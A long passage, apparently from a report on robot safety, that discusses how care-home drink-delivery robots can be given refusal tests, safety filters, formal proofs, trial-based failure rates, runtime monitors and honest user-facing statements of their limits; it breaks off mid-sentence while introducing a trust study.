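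Newer ASIMOV tests put a model in charge of a robot. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, plans a task and calls a separate action model to carry out the movements, so it can refuse to make a dangerous call. The ASIMOV-Agentic test covers four abilities, according to Google DeepMind's *Evals*:

- refusing tasks that violate the robot's operating constraints
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person is too close
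- keeping the action model away from tasks it probably can't do
- asking for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. The newest test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, was released on 10 November 2026 and measures resistance to attempts to get round a model's safety rules. Google reported 99.5% resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

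A model could resist every such attempt and still fail to identify a cup as hot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a summary of the model's uses and limitations, prohibits safety-critical uses, such as healthcare. A manufacturer that used the model for planning in a care-home robot would therefore need another safeguard against scalds.

Checking instructions also works better for some hazards than others. The instruction "Give her the bottle from under the sink" is itself dangerous, and a model that recognises the bottle as bleach can refuse it. "Take him his tea" becomes dangerous only if the policy chooses a path over the bed. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists systems that check at later stages. RoboGuard compares a plan with formal rules about the order of events, and Safety Chip blocks individual actions that break such rules and prompts the model for another. In the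 care home, one such rule might be that the robot must measure a cup's temperature before carrying it out of the kitchen.

Several checks protect less if they share a weakness. *LEASH* (2026) reports harm rates between 9% and 77% across six models controlling robots, and adds a safety layer with three gates. The planner and all three gates use the same safety policy, which keeps them consistent, but a hazard missing from the policy could get past all of them.

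### Refusing and moving in LIBERO-Safety

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal and movement separately, using 75 simulated tasks in five groups. Each group has five tasks at each of three difficulty levels. One group, which was run on two models, measures how often a model refuses a dangerous instruction paired with a still view of a scene.

| Type of instruction | RoboBrain2.0 refused | RynnBrain refused |
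|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious | 80% | 56% |
| Dangerous because of physics | 40% | 72% |
| Subtle trap | 20% | 36% |

Both models did worst on the subtle trap, which is closest to the case of a confused resident who asks for "the blue drink" when she means the bleach. The figures are rough, because each comes from ten attempts at each of only five tasks. RoboBrain2.0 would have got exactly these scores by always refusing four, two and one of the five. The measure also counts only dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything, including harmless requests for tea, would score 100%.

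The other four groups test movement: grasping objects safely, working with people, avoiding clutter, and avoiding hands that are holding things. Cui and colleagues generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, trained eight general-purpose robot models on them, and counted an attempt as successful only if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety constraint. The best model overall, π0.5, succeeded in 83–89% of attempts when working with people but only 51–59% around occupied hands. In the grasping tasks, its success rate fell from 79% with objects in their usual positions to 35% with objects in unfamiliar orientations. This matters for a hot mug, which the robot has to hold so that the handle is free for the resident.

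Training π0.5 on 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50 reduced its collisions in the hardest hand-avoidance tasks slightly, from 12.7% to 10.0%. It failed without colliding in nearly two-fifths of attempts. Cui and colleagues found that models often stalled until time ran out, or successfully picked up the wrong one of several similar objects. In the care home, a robot that picked up the wrong cup could bring Mrs Hall somebody else's scalding coffee.

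Refusal tests based on a still image can miss dangers that develop during a task. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines 1,092 single-moment tasks with 540 that follow a longer course of action.

### Turning a rule into geometry

Another approach uses language only to set up a geometric limit, which a safety filter then enforces. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes such a system for robots that move around among people. A language module fits the user's sentence into prepared templates. A perception module then finds the objects and areas that the sentence refers to and tracks them in three dimensions.

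For "never carry a hot drink over a person", the template could be "keep A at least r metres outside the outline of B, measured horizontally". The filter would then keep the following quantity from falling below zero, as a control barrier function does for ordinary distance:

h = (horizontal distance from the cup to the person's outline) − r

The distance that spilled tea travels sets a minimum for r. If the cup is moving at 0.5 metres per second, 60 centimetres above the bed, tea that slops out falls for √(2 × 0.6 / 9.8) ≈ 0.35 seconds and lands about 17 centimetres further on. Setting r to 30 centimetres would cover this and leave some room for splashes and measurement errors.

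With this method, the care-home manager could check the completed template before the robot used it. She might notice, for example, that "keep hot drinks away from Mrs Hall" had become a two-metre exclusion zone that would also keep out Mrs Hall's own tea. But some rules, such as "don't startle the man in room 15", don't fit a template. The perception module may also mistake a man asleep under a duvet for bedding, in which case the filter would calculate h correctly for everyone else but not for him.

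### Filters that take a rule in words

Learned filters can do without templates. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained filters that take camera images, the robot's own position and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". Let h(s) be positive when state s obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it. The filter is built on the quantity

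V(s) = max over policies of (min over future times of h)

V is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible, so it is negative once a breach is unavoidable. In practice, a neural network estimates a similar score for each proposed action. If the score is too low, the filter samples other actions and, from those that score high enough, picks the one closest to the original.

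The network's input is π0.5's internal representation of the images and the sentence, averaged into 2,048 numbers. Because this input includes the sentence, the network can score the same scene as safe under one rule and unsafe under another.

Tabbara and colleagues tested the idea in simulation, on 50 scenes per task. The rules named one or two of three objects to avoid while the robot moved a block or wiped up dirt, or the colour of the next block to pick up while it built a stack of three or four. The underlying controller ignored the rules. For each task, they compared one general filter with a set of specialised filters, each trained on a single rule. These are the results with cameras:

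| Task and measure | No filter | Specialised filters | General filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collided | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Moving a block: finished | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping: collided | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Three blocks: picked up only the right ones | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Four blocks: picked up only the right ones | 0% | 50% | 64% |

With 50 scenes, the difference between 46% and 56% is only five collisions, so neither type of filter is clearly better when the robot is moving a block. The general filter has a practical advantage because nobody has to train a new one for every rule. But both types let through many collisions, and the robot got much less work done.

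Better cameras would solve only part of the problem. Even when the simulator gave the general filter every object's exact position, the robot collided in 46% of the block-moving scenes and 48% of the wiping scenes. The filter failed to prevent these collisions even though it had nothing left to recognise.

The general filter did respond to the words. When the controller steered towards an object in the block-moving task, the robot touched it 26% of the time if the rule named it and 74% if it didn't. With objects that were absent from the filter's training, these figures were 52% and 60%, so the rule made little difference. New block colours didn't reduce the share of correct runs with three blocks, but with four they reduced it from 64% to 44%. All the rules were of two familiar types, avoiding something or picking something up, so "Never put hot tea within reach of somebody who is asleep"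 would be a new type. Tabbara and colleagues say that their filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey the rule.

They also examined whether vision-language models could define what counts as a breach, which would help with spills and other failures that are hard to express as distances. They showed eleven models 500 scenes, half containing a breach. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly identified 95% of the harmless scenes but only 56% of the breaches, and several others classified almost every scene as safe. The successor to ER 1.6, ER 2, detects failures from video, which should help, but the study did not include it.

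### A measured rate or a firm promise

This evidence gives manufacturers a reason to offer semantic limits only as measured rates, such as "the robot carries a hot drink over a person in at most one delivery in a thousand". Nobody can prove that a neural network will recognise every sleeper under every duvet. Stating a rate is honest about this, but the rate applies only to conditions like those of the trials. It will be higher in a home with more bedridden residents, because q rises. It also gives the manager little to act on, since she can't rearrange a bedroom to avoid one delivery in a thousand.

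The alternative is to restrict the robot's tasks and objects until the semantic limit permits everything that some measurable limit permits. A robot that stays within the measurable limit then also keeps the semantic one, without having to interpret it.

For hot drinks, the manufacturer could make the robot carry cups only in a low holder on its base, and let the arm lift them out only over tables marked on its map. The manufacturer can test such a limit by looking for a case that M permits and S forbids, such as lifting a cup out over a table where a resident's hand is resting. It can exclude this case by making the arm wait until a depth sensor finds that part of the table clear. The robot then treats every cup as hot and any obstruction as a possible hand, so it doesn't have to recognise a person or judge whether a drink is hot.

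A thermometer in the holder would be simpler still. If the robot can't leave the kitchen until every drink is below, say, 50 degrees, it never carries a hot drink near residents, and the arm's path matters much less. The drawback is that residents get lukewarm tea. The promise also holds only if the thermometer works and nobody adds a hot drink along the way.

Restricting the objects the robot can handle would help keep it from serving bleach. It could accept only the home's own cups, filled by kitchen staff, and have no means of opening the cleaning cupboard. Someone could still pour bleach into a cup, but the kitchen staff can check for that, whereas they can't check what a neural network will recognise.

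Some semantic limits can't be handled this way. Some residents can't safely swallow thin liquids and need thickened drinks, but a limit on the arm's movement can't ensure that each resident gets the right cup. Electronic tags on cups and wristbands would make the match measurable, provided that staff put the right drink in each cup. Tags wouldn't work for a limit such as "be considerate", because it doesn't refer to any particular object that could be tagged.

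Restrictions seem right for a short list of severe and foreseeable harms, including scalding and poisoning. Restricting everything would remove the flexibility that makes a general-purpose robot worth buying, and no list of hazards will be complete. For other harms, the most a manufacturer can honestly offer is a measured failure rate. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Such layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If a vision model misclassifies a sleeping man as bedding, a thermometer still works, but a second model given the same image may well make the same mistake.

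As with the safety filter, learning must not change these restrictions. Suppose Mrs Hall complains that her tea is cold, and a care worker tells the robot to bring it hotter. If the robot could raise its own temperature threshold, the firm promise would last only until the first complaint. One solution is to let spoken rules remove permissions but never add them, so that each new rule leaves the robot with a smaller M. If the robot misunderstood a rule, it might then fail to bring Mrs Hall something, but it could not carry scalding tea over anyone's bed.

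## Verifying that the limits hold

The robot can't relax the half-metre limit, but the limit holds only if the filter calculates correctly, the sensors find people and the brakes stop the robot in time. The manufacturer can prove some of this and has to test the rest. It must then work out how much of that evidence still applies once the robot has learned something new.

### Proving the parts that don't learn

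In model checking, a computer works through every sequence of steps that a program could take and looks for one that breaks a stated rule, whereas ordinary testing tries the program in only some situations. Model checking works best on short programs with explicit rules, so it suits a robot's safety decisions much better than its vision.

Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Manchester, have applied formal verification to autonomous systems for years. In this work, the robot's main decisions are made by an agent, which is a short program written in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes how researchers used a model checker called AJPF to verify an agent that controlled a pilotless aircraft. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*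 (2026), AJPF examines the agent code itself before the robot runs it, so the check doesn't slow the robot down.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used AJPF on a four-wheeled robot designed to inspect nuclear sites. Unverified navigation software steers the robot. Beside it runs a small agent with a single plan: if it believes that an obstacle is within 5 centimetres, it orders a stop. The model checker proved this property:

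always (the agent believes it is too close → eventually the agent believes it has stopped)

The researchers also proved that, in a model of the software that passes commands to the wheels, a stop order replaces every speed command with zero. In simulation, the agent had to intervene repeatedly. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time.

The proof does not show that the robot will stop in time, or that it will physically stop at all. "Eventually" sets no deadline, because AJPF can't express one. The property also concerns the agent's beliefs, and the agent adds the belief that it has stopped as soon as it sends the order to stop, so the proof would still hold if somebody disconnected the brakes. The care-home robot needs 7.5 centimetres to brake from 0.5 metres per second. If it started braking at that speed 5 centimetres from an obstacle, it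 would hit the obstacle, and the proven statement would still be true. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify timing, sensor processing or the operating system, and that a robot can stop somewhere dangerous.

A proof is also only as complete as the rule it checks. In *LEAP*, Fan, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to define all the valid ways to do a task. The definition is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and software checks each proposed motion against it before the robot moves. They note that the check covers only what the definition states. If a definition of "hand over the tea" omits temperature, the check can approve handing someone a scalding cup.

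Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out what it takes to apply a proof to a real machine:

(the model has the property) and (the assumptions are true of the real system) ⇒ (the real system has the property)

A survey of 104 papers found 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. More than half of the labels used to sort these assumptions by type concerned modelling, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Anyone reading a proof that a robot keeps its distance should therefore look for a stated limit on sensor error, but often won't find one.

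### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can also try to prove properties of a learned policy directly. A neural network verifier takes a whole range of inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph, and calculates a range that contains all the resulting outputs. If every output in that range is acceptable, the verifier has proved that the policy's output is acceptable for all those inputs. But the calculation overestimates the range a little at each layer, so the final range may be too wide to prove anything. The verifier can then split the inputs into smaller ranges and try again, as long as time allows.

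Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems that the best verification tools can attempt. In one set, the tools check whether a small network in an indoor robot, using images of 32 by 56 pixels, still recognises an object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set uses transformers, the type of network behind general-purpose robot models, but these have only two or three layers and are about 60% accurate. A leading verifier was also given 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems about image classifiers trained for robustness. It ran out of time on 5% of all the problems and on 14% of those for one network.

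Verifiers have bugs too. The tool that came fourth in the main track gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

The competition problems most similar to the care home case require proofs that cover a whole space of states, including a proof that the system can always stay safe. Two to six numbers describe each state. That might be enough for a wheeled base's position, direction and speed, but a camera image contains many thousands of numbers.

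*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) examines how far a small shift in a camera's position could change a robot's action. It describes verifying a modern camera-to-action policy from end to end as intractable. Its method freezes the large image-processing network, reduces the uncertainty to a few numbers, and verifies only the small network that turns those numbers into actions. The link between the images and the numbers then depends on calibration data.

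*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates the minimum that a perception network must get right for the rest of the system to be safe, without verifying the network itself. A monitor checks the network's outputs against this minimum while the system runs. For the care-home robot, the requirement might be that the sensors never overestimate a person's distance by more than 20 centimetres, which the manufacturer can at least test.

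### How many trials are enough

Rachman and colleagues' robot makes 10,000 movements a day, so at 99% reliability it makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of these may be harmless, but the more movements a task takes, the more likely it is to include a mistake. If a delivery takes 100 movements and mistakes are independent, only 37% of deliveries (0.99¹⁰⁰) contain no mistakes.

The 3/n rule of thumb for trials without a failure approximates an exact formula. Suppose the robot breaks a limit with probability p in each trial. The chance of n independent trials without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a high p, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, which gives a 95% upper limit of

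p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a breach | Upper limit on the breach rate | Breaches this allows in 10,000 movements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If a robot makes 10,000 movements a day, 300 movements without a breach can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that it breaks a limit 100 times a day. A claim of at most 1 breach in 10,000 movements needs about 30,000 movements without a breach, and even that rate allows one breach a day. To support a claim of less than one breach a year, the robot would have to work for about three years without one. If one breach occurs during the 30,000 movements, the upper limit on the breach rate rises to about 1 in 6,300, and the manufacturer needs about 47,000 movements in total, with no further breaches, to get back to 1 in 10,000.

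Published robot tests are far smaller. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, say that tests of robot arms on real hardware often stop at 10 to 60 trials. Researchers often use two-sided intervals, which are slightly stricter. With these, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) calculates that ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and *Physical AI* (2026) gives 83.2% for twenty in twenty. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real trials to measure a success rate to within ten percentage points. It also quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

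Developers can learn more from each trial by recording a graded score instead of a pass or fail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a difference between policies that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a continuous score. For the half-metre limit, developers can record how close the robot came. A hundred deliveries in which it never came nearer than 90 centimetres are more reassuring than a hundred in which it came as near as 51. To estimate a breach rate from near misses, however, developers must make an assumption about how often the robot does things it hasn't yet done in a trial.

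### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials cost less than real ones and let developers test scenes that would endanger real residents. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) investigates whether a few real trials and many simulated ones can together give a valid confidence interval. One way to combine them is to recreate each real trial in the simulator and add the average difference between the real and simulated results to the simulated estimate. Suppose the simulated robot breaks a limit in 1% of 10,000 deliveries. In 100 deliveries run both in simulation and in reality, the real robot breaks it three times and the simulated one once. The difference is two percentage points, so the estimate rises from 1% to 3%.

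According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, pairing real and simulated trials in this way saves up to a quarter of the real trials when their results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated. It helps less with rare breaches. If the results agree in all of 100 pairs, the simulator could still be missing breaches in up to 3% of real deliveries, and a million more simulated runs wouldn't reduce that figure. Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur, since even one simulated collision with a walking frame gives engineers something to fix.

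### The assurance case

Some claims are too demanding for trials of the whole robot. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a paper by an IEEE working group that includes Dennis and Fisher, give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. Supporting this with trials alone would take about three million hours without an accident, or more than 300 years for a single vehicle. Engineers instead work out how reliable each part must be and collect evidence for each part separately. An assurance case is the argument that joins this evidence to the main claim. For the half-metre limit, it might look like this:

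| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With correct inputs, the filter stops the robot in time | Mathematical proof | The model of the robot's motion |
| Every motor command passes through the filter | Model checking of the software | The operating system or the wiring |
| The sensors never place a person more than 20 cm too far away | Trials with varied people, clothes and postures | A resident unlike anyone in the trials |
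| The brakes stop the robot within 0.3 seconds | Measurements at full load on a dry floor | Wear, or a wet floor |
| Learning and updates can't alter any of these parts | Access controls and checksums | A route that nobody thought of |

The upper limits on failure rates add up. If trials show that the sensors and the brakes each fail in at most 1 in 10,000 deliveries, one or the other could fail in up to 2 in 10,000, and no proof about the filter can lower that limit. Confidence also falls, because 95% confidence in each claim may mean only 90% confidence that both are true.

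*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, argues that such a case is useful only in its intended context and should state explicitly what it does and doesn't guarantee. A table can also look complete when a row is missing. If nobody thought about a resident who falls towards the robot, every row may be correct and the robot may still hurt her.

### When the robot changes

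Trial results go out of date when the robot learns. If staff teach it on Tuesday to take corners faster, the 30,000 deliveries it made without incident up to Monday are evidence about an earlier version of the robot.

Manufacturers have four main ways to check that an adaptive robot stays within its limits. They can verify only a fixed filter, verify everything the robot is allowed to become, test again after each change, or monitor the robot in use and withdraw the claim when its assumptions fail. For the half-metre limit, a fixed filter with monitored assumptions gives the most protection for the money. Limits that depend on a learned model's judgement need new tests after each change. Verifying the whole range of adaptation doesn't yet work for robots of this size, though it would be the most satisfying answer.

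### Verifying only the filter

Verifying the filter, the sensors and the brakes once is cheap, but it works only for limits that a fixed component can enforce.

Evidence from trials can still become misleading if the robot's behaviour changes afterwards. Suppose the sensors work badly near glass doors, and the robot rarely passed any during its trials. If it then learns a short cut past a glass door and uses it ten times a day, its breach rate rises even though the filter and sensors have not changed. The manufacturer should therefore test the sensors in the parts of the building where they are most likely to fail, not just along the robot's usual routes.

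Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) raise another objection in *SafeAdapt*, which is that a filter can hide that a policy no longer behaves safely on its own. The robot then relies more and more on a component meant as a backup. Counting the filter's interventions takes almost no effort, and a rising count would be a good reason to look at what the robot has been learning.

### Verifying everything the robot may become

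Before a policy learns a new task, Anisimov and colleagues prove that it will stay safe on the old one. In their main test, the policy crosses a frozen lake, a grid with holes in the ice. Learning starts from a safe policy with parameters θ₀. Their software lists every square from which some move could lead into a hole. It then looks for the widest range, from θ₀ − α to θ₀ + α, in which every policy chooses a safe move on all those squares. The policy can learn by any method, as long as the software moves any parameter outside its range back to the edge after each step.

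The policy gives each move a probability and takes the likeliest. The proof uses the fact that if a square has k safe moves and their probabilities add up to more than k/(k + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1). The probabilities of the unsafe moves then add up to less than 1/(k + 1), so the likeliest move must be safe. With two safe moves, for example, their total must exceed two-thirds. The software calculates the lowest total that any parameters in the range could produce, and accepts the range only if that total is above the threshold.

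They then trained the policy on a second lake with holes in different places, repeating the experiment ten times. After ordinary retraining, only 10% of runs on the first lake were still safe. A common method that penalises large changes to important parameters kept 60% safe, and SafeAdapt kept 100% safe. All three methods mastered the second lake. On larger lakes, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task.

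The guarantee covers only the first lake. If the care-home robot learned its way around a new wing by this method, the method would guarantee its good behaviour in the old wing but not in the new one. The method also needs a complete list of dangerous situations, which is possible for a 16-square grid but not feasible for a lounge seen through cameras. Finally, the policy must always take its most likely action, but many general-purpose robot models choose actions with some randomness.

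*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) develops the underlying method and applies it to fine-tuning large pretrained models. The paper reports that the method avoids forgetting at least as well as methods without guarantees. This is encouraging for manufacturers' updates, though a certificate for a robot would still need a precise description of safe behaviour.

### Testing again

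A manufacturer can freeze each new version and repeat the trials. At 100 deliveries a day, 300 deliveries take three days, but 30,000 take 300 days, and staff will have corrected the robot again by then. A fleet of 16 robots could make 30,000 deliveries in under three weeks, but only if all 16 run the same version. The practical course is to save up corrections and apply them once a month under a plan agreed in advance, although Mrs Hall would then wait weeks for the robot to learn where to stop.

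Comparing the new version with the old can take fewer trials if the testers may stop early. Snyder and colleagues start a running total at 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiply it by

1 + ξ × (new version's score − old version's score)

where scores run from 0 to 1 and ξ, also between 0 and 1, depends on earlier results. If the new version is no better, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so testers can declare an improvement as soon as it does. On data from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated trials, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size. The savings matter because, according to *Physical AI*, a conventional test needs about 356 trials of each policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from 70%.

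A better average score still doesn't show that the robot keeps its limits, so testers have to count breaches separately.

Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A robot that breaks a limit in 1% of deliveries has a 5% chance of completing 300 without a breach. If engineers keep adjusting and retesting it, but none of the adjustments help, the robot is more likely than not to have passed by the 14th attempt. The record of a successful test should therefore include the failed tests before it.

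Leahy and colleagues suggest that a robot might one day verify itself again, for instance by running new simulations after it has learned something. They add that somebody would then have to verify the robot's self-verification process.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A proof about a robot's behaviour depends on assumptions that can stop being true, even if the robot never learns. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) proposes a monitor that checks during operation whether the assumptions made at design time still hold. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a vehicle that researchers had used a model of its surroundings to prove would keep a safe distance. The vehicle makes a safe stop if another comes closer than the model allows. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*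 (2024), software turns the assumptions in a task description into a monitor that compares the situation before and after an action. Such a monitor could detect, for example, that a cup has moved since the robot put it down.

The care-home robot could monitor its own brakes. Its separation distance of 0.77 metres, before margins, is based on stopping from 0.5 metres per second in 0.3 seconds. If a stop takes 0.6 seconds, the floor is probably wet, and the robot could halve its speed. It would then stop in 0.3 seconds and need a separation distance of 0.70 metres, which is less than the original 0.77.

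Monitoring takes few resources and keeps working while the robot learns, but the warning can come too late. The robot detects a wet floor only by braking on it, and that first long stop may end in a collision. A monitor also checks only the assumptions that someone wrote down. As Leahy and colleagues point out, a monitor can detect weak brakes but can't determine whether the robot should brake earlier, avoid certain areas or stop altogether, so engineers have to choose and verify the response beforehand.

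They also recommend that the robot alert its users when a change has weakened its verification. One approach they cite, the dynamic assurance case, keeps the argument linked to information that changes after delivery. In the care home, a failed brake check could automatically suspend the half-metre claim. If that happened every afternoon when the cleaners mopped the floor, the home would have good reason to ask for a claim with weaker assumptions.

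### Detecting failures during operation

Other monitors try to predict failures from the policy's internal signals. In one method, SAFE, a small network reads these signals at every step and estimates the risk that the attempt will fail. The developers set the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of earlier successful attempts would have caused false alarms. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses similar thresholds, but tries to identify the moment when a failure begins. This is important for a robot carrying tea, because an alarm after the spill is too late to prevent it.

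These thresholds are reliable only if the robot's work resembles the attempts used to set them. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) therefore added attempts with extra objects in the scene and reworded instructions. It measured results with the F1 score, which is high when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. The table gives average scores over nine thresholds and, for comparison, the score from raising an alarm on every attempt.

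| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every row of the results table. But with π0 on a real robot, raising an alarm on every attempt scored higher than either detector, partly because the robot failed in more than half of the attempts. Constant alarms would be useless in a care home, but a detector that scores below them is far from supporting a promise that the robot will stay within its limits. Both detectors also predict only whether a task will fail, so they could miss a robot that delivers the tea successfully but comes much too close to someone.

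Rajaprakash and colleagues kept the policy frozen throughout. In a learning robot, a correction could change the signals the detector reads. The manufacturer would then have to check the detector after each change as well, and perhaps retrain it and set its thresholds again.

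## Telling users the limits before use and after a change

A long assurance case does little to help someone decide where to put a walking frame. A care-home manager may spend ten minutes on the robot's paperwork, and a visitor may only glance at a sign. Both need the same few facts, in different amounts of detail: what the robot will not do, what it may start to do, where its limits apply, how sure the manufacturer is of them, what can change, and what to do if a limit fails.

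The last three matter because somebody who reads only "stops half a metre away" can't tell whether that limit is proven or only hoped for, doesn't know to check it again after an update, and has no plan for when the robot comes too close. Manufacturers may be tempted to leave them out, because including any of them means admitting that something could go wrong.

### Two statements for one robot

A card for residents and visitors, in large print beside the lounge door, could read:

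> This robot brings drinks. It learns from the staff, so it may take new routes or stop nearer to you than it did last week. It should always stop at least half a metre away, about the width of a dining chair. It can't get out of your way quickly, so please don't step into its path. Its drinks are warm, not hot. If it comes too close or bumps into anything, call a member of staff.

The manager's version covers the same ground in more detail. Its figures are illustrative.

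| Subject | Statement for the manager |
|---|---|
| Fixed limits | The robot does not move itself to within half a metre of a person or drive faster than 0.5 metres per second. It does not leave the kitchen with a drink above 50 degrees. |
| What it may learn | Routes, delivery times and any stopping distance of half a metre or more. A correction in one room can change what it does in every room. |
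| Conditions | Indoors, with clean cameras and at most six cups. The distance limit allows for wet corridors but not for a freshly mopped kitchen. We have not tested the robot with people lying on the floor. People can still walk into it. |
| Confidence | The robot breaks the distance limit in at most 2 of 10,000 deliveries, at 90% confidence. The temperature limit depends on one thermometer, which staff should check every week. |
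| What can change | Staff corrections can change the robot's habits but not its limits. Only our updates can change the limits, and we will write to you before they do. |
| If a limit fails | Press the red button, keep residents away, leave the robot off, note the time and room, and ring us. |

At 100 deliveries a day, the stated rate allows about seven breaches of the distance limit a year. The card therefore uses "should always stop" instead of an advertisement's "never comes close". A relative who read "never" and then saw a breach would have good reason to doubt the rest of the card.

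The card tells residents to call staff, even if the robot also retreats from a raised hand, because instructions for a failure shouldn't rely on the part that may have failed. A robot that has come too close may not have detected the person, and then it may not detect the hand either.

The most valuable line for the manager is probably the one about corrections spreading from room to room. If she had read it before the care worker corrected the robot in room 12, she could have checked on the man in room 15.

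### "Learns your preferences safely"

A marketing department might prefer to say "Learns your preferences safely." The word "your" doesn't make clear that the robot applies Mrs Hall's preference for a nearer cup to everyone. "Preferences" could mean which tea someone likes or how far the robot stays from their knees. "Safely" gives no limit on distance, speed or temperature, so almost nothing the robot did could prove it false. If the robot stopped ten centimetres from a resident without touching her, the manufacturer could still call that safe.

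The manager would arrange the lounge the same way whether the real limit was ten centimetres or a metre, but she might supervise the robot less because the phrase reassured her. A more technical version, such as "adapts within approved limits", has the same fault because she still wouldn't know what the limits are.

### Five audiences and a scale from 0 to 5

The roboticist Alan Winfield argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that an elderly person needn't understand her care robot as well as the engineer who repairs it does. The engineering association IEEE built a standard on this idea. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft, and *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) is the final text.

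The draft names five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. To award a level, an assessor checks whether the robot or its documents have a particular feature. For the users of a robot, the levels are roughly these:

| Level | What users get |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
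| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | A function that answers "Why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | A function that answers "What would you do if …?" |

The draft does not define level 5 for users. A manufacturer can also give users level 2 without level 1, whereas level 3 for accident investigators includes everything in level 2.

Winfield and colleagues give an example close to the drinks robot, in which an imaginary company designs a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. The company chooses levels 1 and 2 for users. For bystanders, it adds lights and sounds that show what the machine is doing, and public information about the data the machine stores. For accident investigators, it chooses level 3, a log that includes the robot's main decisions. It doesn't choose level 4, which would add the reasons for those decisions, partly because the cleaner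 will not learn. The drinks robot does learn, so by the same reasoning its manufacturer should record the reasons. An investigator would also want to know which corrections the robot had stored at the time of the accident.

The separate scales are useful because they make a manufacturer explain what it is leaving out and for whom. The overall claim of compliance is much weaker, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. Winfield and colleagues themselves consider it misleading to state only that a system is compliant.

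A manual meets level 1 by describing how the robot will behave, but that description may be wrong once the robot has learned from a few corrections. An outdated manual arguably fails the draft's definition of transparency, which requires honest information. Yet none of the user levels that Winfield and colleagues list requires anyone to check the manual again. A manufacturer of an adaptive robot can keep meeting level 1 only by describing the limits on the robot's behaviour and dating any statement about its habits.

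### What happened when people learned of a model's limits

Honest disclosure might not change people's beliefs. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, using an AI system that looks for skin cancer. Their 418 participants, a broadly representative British sample, each judged 15 of its predictions. With each image, participants saw the system's melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas of the image that had influenced it. They then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, both on scales from 0 to 100.

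Beforehand, the researchers had given each participant one of five introductions:

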